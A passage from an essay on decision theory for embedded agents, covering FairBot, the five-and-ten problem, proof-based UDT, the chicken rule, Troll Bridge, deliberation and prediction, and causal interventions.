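Critch developed the theorem for a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoners' dilemma against an opponent whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of limited length that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both find it and do so, and the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, at first all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

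The argument about the two bills has the same form, so a limit protects the agent only if it is low, and nobody knows how low it must be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two FairBots in a specific proof system as an open problem, which would first require showing that the system meets the conditions of Critch's theorem. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so no computer could check all of them up to even a few hundred symbols. A practical agent would have to search selectively, and its choice could depend on which proofs it tried.

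### A program that always outputs Low

In the five-and-ten problem, a false antecedent makes the better option look bad. It can also make an option look good. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an algorithm for proof-based decision theory, which they call "proof-based UDT" after the updateless decision theory it is meant to formalise. We give it the code of a program A, which acts, and of an environment E, which determines the outcome. It tries to identify the best action available to A:

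1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Start with the best outcome and go through the actions one by one. For each, check whether Peano Arithmetic proves "if A takes this action, then E produces this outcome". If it does, return that action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next outcome and repeat.
4. If no action passes for any outcome, return the alphabetically first action.

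No computer could run this algorithm, because no program can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein intended it as a definition of the best choice. It does well in some cases where other theories do poorly. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* applies it to a prisoners' dilemma between two copies of one program. The best payoff, 3, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. Two copies always do the same thing, so the algorithm finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and recommends cooperation.

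The paper then considers a program that always outputs "Low". Of the three actions, High brings 3, Med brings 2 and Low brings 1. Suppose the algorithm checks Med before High.

1. The best outcome is 3, so the algorithm looks for a proof of "if A outputs Med, then E produces 3".
2. A's entire code is an instruction to output Low, so arithmetic proves that A doesn't output Med.
3. So "if A outputs Med, then E produces 3" is provable, because its antecedent is provably false.
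4. The algorithm returns Med.

Med actually brings 2. If the algorithm had checked High before Med, it would have returned High, which is correct, but only by luck, since the same reasoning would have worked for any action that A doesn't take. Checking Low first makes no difference, because A does output Low and gets 1, so there is no proof that Low brings 3. In effect, the algorithm recommends whichever untaken action comes first in its list. For a program that always outputs High, with Med ahead of High in the list, it would recommend Med even though High is the best action.

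Even if a program can only output Low, a programmer deciding which word to put in its code could sensibly ask what each of the three would lead to. The code of E is enough to answer that question, and the algorithm goes wrong because it also uses the code of A. Soares and Fallenstein have some sympathy with the objection that such a program has no options, so it makes no sense to ask which is best. They wonder whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

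According to Soares and Fallenstein, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has shown that the algorithm avoids this mistake when the program it evaluates is itself. LessWrong's *5-and-10* describes an agent that makes the mistake about itself. It reasons that it will never take the $5, because $10 is more. "I take the $5" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets an enormous sum. So it takes the $5. This agent reached a false conclusion, that it would never take the $5, whereas the agent in *Embedded Agency* proved only truths. Its error was to infer "I will never take the $5" from "$10 is more", which assumes that the agent chooses well.

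### Where the fault lies

Löb's theorem doesn't cause these failures. Two FairBots use it to reach a good result, and the always-Low example doesn't depend on it. FairBot looks for a proof of an unconditional statement about what its opponent does, so it can't be misled by a conditional about something that never happens.

Both failures come from ranking options by material conditionals. An indirect proof needs only one consequence that can't be true, but ranking options requires one correct payoff for each. The agent in *Embedded Agency* can prove both that taking the $10 gives it $10 and that taking it gives it $0. The evaluator can prove that Med gives 1, that it gives 2, and that it gives 3. Their recommendations then depend on which of these proofs they look for, or look for first.

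Material conditionals would have done no damage if the search had used only the code of the world, U. From that code, we can prove that outputting 5 brings $5 and that outputting 10 brings $10. We can't prove that outputting 10 brings nothing, because U's code doesn't settle what A does. The search goes wrong because it can also use every provable fact about the agent, including which action it takes. Demski accepted a reader's correction that a false antecedent causes trouble for a formal reasoner only when the reasoner can prove it is false.

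When we asked what Ann would get by taking the $5, we could set aside the premise that she always takes the larger sum. The agent can't do this so easily, because what a fixed program outputs follows from arithmetic, and the search needs arithmetic for everything else. Giving up explosion wouldn't be enough either. Suppose that the agent has proved that it outputs 5, and asks what would follow if it output 10:

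1. A program has only one output, so 5 = 10.
2. Subtracting 5 from each side, 0 = 5.
3. Doubling each side, 0 = 10.
4. U outputs 10 when A does, so U outputs 0.

Each step is ordinary arithmetic, and none of them uses explosion. Johansson's minimal logic would allow them all. The reasoning resembles Williamson's argument that Ben would have got his sum right if 5 + 7 were 13, but here a program would act on the result.

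The critic of indirect proof was right to worry about conditionals concerning actions that an agent doesn't take. This agent loses $5 by relying on them as material conditionals. But the loss is no reason to doubt the proofs. An outside theorist who used lines 1 to 8 to predict what the agent will do would be correct.

Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't by itself solve the problem, since an agent that is certain of its action faces the same division by zero as in Ann's case. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* restates the five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This agent isn't guaranteed to learn to take the $10, because it can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

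Demski and Garrabrant use the example of choosing between two bills because people do it so easily, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how. They don't expect future machines to fail at it. Televan suggested that when he imagines taking the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he wouldn't take it. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said the problem is to specify formally what an agent should be blind to.

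## Can an agent be described so that its alternatives stay open?

The program that takes the $5 goes wrong because it can prove what it will do. An obvious remedy is to design agents that have no beliefs about which option they will choose while they are still choosing. Some philosophers think that rational people are already like this.

### Deciding without predicting

Some philosophers hold that deliberation crowds out prediction: while a person is deciding between two options, she can't rationally assign a probability to taking either of them. On their view, she may still have probabilities for the choices she will face next week, and other people may have probabilities for the choice she is making now. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to reject this thesis. Hájek quotes the remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and disagrees with it.

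One of Spohn's arguments is about betting. We can usually tell how confident someone is from the bets she accepts. If she spends $94 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, she presumably thinks rain is at least 94% likely. Suppose Ann is choosing between the $5 and the $10, and we offer her one of three bets that pay out if she takes the $5.

| Price of the bet | Payout | Price as a share of payout | Ann's total if she bets and takes the $5 |
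|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 | 14% | $11 |
| $100 | $106 | 94% | $11 |
| $1 | $5 | 20% | $9 |

Without a bet, Ann gets $10. So she would accept the bet that costs $100 and take the $5 to win it, but decline the bet that pays $5. If bets measured her confidence, she would be both at least 94% sure and less than 20% sure of taking the $5. Whether she accepts a bet depends only on how much she can gain, because she can always make sure she wins.

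Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also starts from a bet. Suppose we offer Ann $1 if she takes the $10, which she prefers anyway. She would pay any price up to $1 for this bet. If her probability is the rate at which she bets, she is certain that she will take the $10. But Levi holds that people can only choose between things they regard as serious possibilities, so taking the $5 would not be an option and Ann would have nothing to decide. The same argument would remove the worse options from every choice, so the rules of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this by denying that Ann should have such a probability. He argues that it would be useless for deciding what to do, not that having it would be contradictory.

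Hájek replies that betting on an action interferes with the action. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. So Ann's odd bets are a reason not to measure her confidence by bets, and she may still have some confidence about what she will do. He also denies that she has to be certain of choosing rationally, since she may have evidence that she sometimes makes mistakes. Even if she were certain that she wouldn't take the $5, she would still be *able* to take it. This last point seems to me the best reply to Levi, whose argument treats an option that Ann is sure she will reject as one she doesn't have.

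The thesis also restricts beliefs about things other than the agent's choice. If Ann has no probability for taking the $10, she can't have one for leaving with $10 either. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, the thesis rules out his having a probability for her worrying. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, it also rules out a probability for the twin's choice. Levi accepts consequences of this kind. He argues that some well-known puzzles about reliable predictors are not proper decision problems, because stating them requires probabilities for the agent's own options.

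Other theories make self-prediction part of deciding. Hájek reports James Joyce's view that a person's own will gives her better evidence about what she will choose than any onlooker has. Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a series of revised predictions. Ann might start out 50% confident that she will take the $10 bill rather than the $5 bill, which gives her an expected $7.50. Taking the $10 is worth more than that, so she raises her probability of taking it, and she repeats this until it is almost 1.

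Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think the two sides partly mean different things by "credence", the usual word for the probability a person assigns to something. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon pacing the garden. Saying that she is still 75% confident that afternoon would be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. They argue that such gaps are normal in anyone who needs time to think. One could also say that she keeps her old credence until she replaces it, and they don't think much depends on which description we use.

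### Players who do not predict themselves

Economists can model a game so that a player's alternatives stay open while she deliberates. In most models of games, a player already knows which move she will make, so the modeler needs counterfactuals to represent what she expects from her other moves. *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno 2018) instead describes a player's beliefs just before she chooses. She must consider it possible that she will make any given one of her available moves. The model contains no plans for turns that play doesn't reach.

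Take Samet's two-turn game, in which Ann can stop for $2 each or let Bob choose between $1 each and $3 each. There are three possible situations:

- **Stop:** Ann stops.
- **Low:** Ann continues and Bob chooses $1 each.
- **High:** Ann continues and Bob chooses $3 each.

If Ann considers only Stop and Low possible, she thinks continuing would bring her $1, so it is rational for her to stop. If she considers only Stop and High possible, she should continue.

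Bonanno expresses Ann's expectation as a belief in a material conditional, "if Ann continues, Bob chooses $3 each". This is true in Stop just because its antecedent is false. But Ann believes it only if it is true in every situation she considers possible, and it is false in Low. Whether she believes it therefore depends on what she expects from Bob. The proof-based agent went wrong using material conditionals because it could prove that it wouldn't take the $10. Ann avoids this problem because she hasn't ruled out continuing.

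Bonanno proves two results with these models. The first is about games in which nobody moves more than once. If everyone who gets a turn chooses rationally, has no false beliefs, and has no doubt about what each move would lead to, the game ends as it could in a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Ann's stopping is such an ending if Bob plans to choose $1 each. The second result gives the backward induction outcome, but it also requires Ann to believe that Bob would choose rationally if she continued. In longer games, she must believe that he would believe the same about the next player, and so on. This result holds even if some players move more than once.

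The main limitation is that we can't use the models to check whether Ann is right about Bob. If she stops, the model contains no fact about what he would have chosen. Bonanno correctly answers that we only need her beliefs to judge whether she is rational. But then the dispute between Aumann and Stalnaker about how Bob would react to a surprising move becomes a question about which beliefs Ann ought to have, which the models don't answer.

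Players in these models also can't know, while choosing, that they will choose rationally. Bonanno quotes Itzhak Gilboa, who admits he is quite sure he won't jump out of the window tomorrow, but wants to exclude an agent's beliefs about a choice only at the moment the agent makes it.

An economist can stipulate that players have open minds, but a programmer has to build an agent that has one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A fixed program's output is a matter of logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knew its own code would be certain of its action. A less than ideal reasoner might happen to find out. The philosophers' thesis therefore describes a property we want artificial agents to have, but not how to build agents that have it.

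### Acting against any proof

One way to keep an agent's alternatives open is to add a step before it compares payoffs. The agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski, calls this the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent is choosing between the $5 and the $10, and checks every proof up to some fixed length. If arithmetic is consistent, as we assume here, the agent never has to follow the rule, even though the rule seems to call for bad choices.

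1. **Supposition:** the agent finds a proof that it does not take the $5.
2. By its rule, the agent takes the $5.
3. Arithmetic can verify this by following the program step by step. So there is also a proof that the agent takes the $5.
4. **Contradiction:** arithmetic proves both that the agent takes the $5 and that it doesn't, yet arithmetic is consistent.
5. **Discharge:** the agent does not find a proof that it does not take the $5.

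The same argument applies to the $10. This is a sound indirect proof about what an agent will do. Since the program is fixed, the supposition is as impossible as a rational √2, but we use it only to reach a contradiction.

The agent can't complete the argument itself, because line 4 relies on the consistency of arithmetic, which arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent. The rule still leaves the program with only one possible output, since a proof longer than any the agent checks would establish which bill it takes.

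The rule does prevent the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent could prove both that taking the $10 brings $10 and that it brings nothing. A contrary agent that found both proofs could combine them to prove that it doesn't take the $10, and would then take it. We have just seen that this can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. So the agent won't find both proofs, as long as it searches a little further for proofs about its action than for proofs about payoffs. It can easily prove from the code of the world that taking the $10 brings $10, so it won't find the spurious proof that taking the $10 brings nothing.

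The same trick works against some predictors. Demski and Garrabrant note that if you always do the opposite of what you are told you will do, nobody can tell you an accurate prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) uses such an agent to argue that we can't always predict a free choice, even if we know everything about the agent and it chooses without randomness. A predictor who doesn't tell the agent the prediction can still be right.

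### The troll under the bridge

The contrary agent can still reach a strange conclusion about an option it rejects. Troll Bridge, a problem whose mathematics Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat, is designed to show this. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, a bad reason means that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

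- If the agent doesn't cross, it gets 0.
- If it crosses and arithmetic is consistent, it gets +10.
- If it crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, it gets −10.

The agent uses arithmetic to prove what each action leads to and takes the action with the best provable payoff. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing brings +10 or 0, or if it has proved that it won't cross and acts contrarily. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". If we ignore limits on the length of proofs, we can prove B as follows:

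1. **Supposition:** B is provable.
2. **Second supposition:** the agent crosses.
3. So the agent has proved either that it won't cross or that crossing brings +10 or 0.
4. Arithmetic can verify that the agent crosses. If the agent has proved that it won't, arithmetic is inconsistent. If it has proved that crossing brings +10 or 0, arithmetic is also inconsistent, because by line 1 it proves that the payoff is −10.
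5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. **Discharge of line 2:** if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is B.
7. **Discharge of line 1:** if B is provable, then B.
8. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying put brings 0, so it doesn't cross.

The spurious proof about the $10 relied on the agent not taking the $10, whereas here the agent never proves that it won't cross. It proves that crossing would be a sign of bad logic, and that the troll punishes bad logic. But the agent is also certain that crossing will make the bridge explode, even though a program containing only the instruction "cross" would get +10 if arithmetic is consistent.

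*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier version without the troll. One action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the alternative yields 5. The example was meant to refute Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that the lengths of proofs might help us identify genuine counterfactual consequences. According to Demski, methods based on proof length generalise the contrary rule and so have the same problem.

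### Is the agent wrong about the bridge?

Demski doesn't blame the agent for staying put. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But he objects to its certainty that crossing would make the bridge explode, because he thinks it should be unsure. To him, the agent seems to believe that it can make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge.

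Several readers defended the agent. One described the agent's reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. On this view, bad logic leads the agent to cross, so crossing isn't what makes the logic bad.

Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she shouldn't make the move. After a long exchange, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect more bad moves after one that looks bad. He still objected to a player who thinks a move is bad *only* because she expects to play badly after making it.

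A version with probabilities gives Demski a stronger case. This agent normally takes the action with the highest expected payoff, but it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument using Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing would bring the bad payoff, even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion. If it treated the explosion as an ordinary risk, it would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure the bridge would explode. Demski calls refusing to cross an outright mistake, since this agent could have weighed the risk.

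Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditionals are correct for someone else reasoning about it, but wrong for the agent to use when deciding. That seems right. An onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The agent wants to know what would happen if it crossed, but it has answered by treating its own action as evidence about itself. Aumann's theorist and Ann needed different conditionals for the same reason.

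The contrary rule keeps the agent from proving that it will avoid an option, but doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs about that option. Spurious proofs are much more common than trolls, so Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule. He thinks we must either find another way to exclude spurious proofs or accept that agents will sometimes reason like this.

### Leaving some room for chance

People often suggest that the problem would disappear if the agent were a little unsure about itself. It may know its code perfectly, but it can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly. Then no action has a probability of exactly zero, so the agent can condition on any action without dividing by zero.

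The resulting probabilities can still be useless. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth $5 and the right path $10, but damaged circuits would lead to later mistakes costing $100. Given that it goes right, the agent expects to lose $90, so it goes left. But going right implies damage only because the agent otherwise always goes left. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, given that it takes the better action, would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

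Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help either. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the choice between the two bills, it can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

A better idea is to force the agent to try each option. Suppose it chooses between the bills many times and picks at random in one round out of a hundred. Eventually it takes the $10 and sees what it gets. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to pick at random, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent act against its prediction whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is a milder form of the contrary rule.

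This works for the bills because the money is the same whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but it doesn't work when the reason matters. Suppose you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. If you steal once at random, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a freak event, so you learn from experience that stealing is profitable. But if you stole habitually, interviewers would foresee it and nobody would hire you.

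We can also adapt the troll to this kind of agent. The troll now blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, since that isn't a good reason either. An agent that learns only by trial and error may then never learn to cross, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses every time. An agent that also reasons about its own code can again use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is bad.

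Demski describes a particularly frustrating case, without proving it. An agent that uses logical induction and explores at random may cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the proof and never crosses again. So random exploration can teach such an agent to take the $10, but not to keep crossing the bridge.

A commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof, or forget the proof afterwards. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when most of its other opinions were still unreliable. Forgetting could also backfire if someone set up a scheme of rewards and punishments that applied only to agents who had worked out that it existed. An agent that worked this out and then forgot would still face the punishments but would no longer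 know how to avoid them.

In the same discussion, Demski himself proposed letting experience override proof. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely should expect to cross this one safely too, even if it can prove "if I cross, I get −10". His critic worried about an agent that ignores a proof. Demski accepted this drawback and said that any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will fail at the bridge.

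### Intervening on the action

If the agent's expectations shouldn't always follow what it can prove, we need to know which facts it should keep when it imagines acting differently. The standard answer in decision theory is to keep everything that its action doesn't cause. Judea Pearl made this precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if Ann took the $5, we delete every arrow leading into her choice, set the choice to "$5", and work out the effects. Her eyesight and her love of money stay the same because they are causes of her choice, not effects of it, so she ends up with $5 and hasn't misread anything.

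Such an intervention gives the right answer in most of the troublesome cases. The world program U returns 10 when we set the agent's output to 10, whatever we can prove about the agent. For the program that always outputs "Low", an intervention correctly shows that "High" would have brought the most. The agent on the left path can consider going right with its circuits undamaged. At the bridge, crossing doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent, so an agent that weighs probabilities will cross if it is more than 50% confident that arithmetic is consistent.

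Soares and Fallenstein use a story about blackmail to show why keeping causes fixed matters. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly what the system will do. She asks it for $100 million and explains that she asks only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. If the system treats its action as evidence, it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. If it uses an intervention, it sees that paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, so it refuses.

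There are two difficulties, and the more practical one is deciding where to make the cut. A detailed description of a computer contains a great many transistors, but no single item that is "the action". We can usually ignore this. But if some choices take more computation than others and the machine might overheat, what happens inside the agent is part of what we want to evaluate.

A more serious difficulty is that some things depend on the agent's choice without being caused by it. When two copies of one program play the prisoners' dilemma, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An intervention changes one program's action and holds the other's fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. Both programs therefore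 defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2. The comparison relies on outcomes in which identical programs act differently, which can't happen.

Many decision theorists accept this result and say that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if we could change one program after the copying, we should make it defect. But they think that someone writing the program that both players will run should make it cooperate.

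The other player doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose it makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. An agent that takes this into account expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. An agent that evaluates its actions by intervention would still defect. Soares and Fallenstein think an AI system could easily face such a situation with its own programmers, who know a lot about how it works.

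A system that uses interventions also gives in to a different kind of blackmail. This time the researcher has written a virus that will cost both her and the share-trading system at least $150 million unless the system sends her $100 million within a day. She is cautious and releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than not paying, so a system that uses interventions pays. She can predict this, so she releases the virus. She would not have released it if she had known that the system would refuse to pay.

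Demski and Garrabrant mention one possible repair, which is to treat exact copies of the agent as fully under its "logical control" and less similar programs as less under its control. They leave open how to measure this.

### Changing the logic

Another way to decide what to keep is to weaken the logic. An agent whose program provably outputs 5 could then suppose that it outputs 10 without being able to derive every statement. Giving up explosion isn't enough, so the agent also has to give up some arithmetic while keeping enough to work out what it would be paid.

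Impossible worlds allow for this, but neither they nor Huang and Wen's 2026 logic determines which arithmetic to keep. Even if we treat "this program outputs 10" as a supposition that leaves logic intact, we still have to decide which facts about numbers hold in the worlds where it is true, and a logic can't settle that by itself.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested combining logic with causation. The agent would accept a proof about a payoff only if each step ran from cause to effect. It could then reject the argument about the bridge, which goes backwards from crossing to the state of the agent's logic. The idea is still only a sketch, and it would also need an account of copies, because one copy's choice doesn't cause another's.

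Because the proof-based method of Soares and Fallenstein uses the program's code, it handles copies well but recommends "Med" to a program that always outputs "Low". An intervention avoids that mistake by ignoring how the program works, but as a result it treats two copies as if they could act differently. To do well in both cases, an agent would have to set aside the fact that it outputs "Low" while keeping the fact that its copy's output matches its own.

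Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone outside the problem can easily describe an agent so that its alternatives stay open. When we describe a choice, we leave a gap for the agent and ask how different programs would do in it. For a game between copies, we put the same program in two gaps. But the agent is already part of the world it is reasoning about, and it would have to work out for itself where the gaps are.
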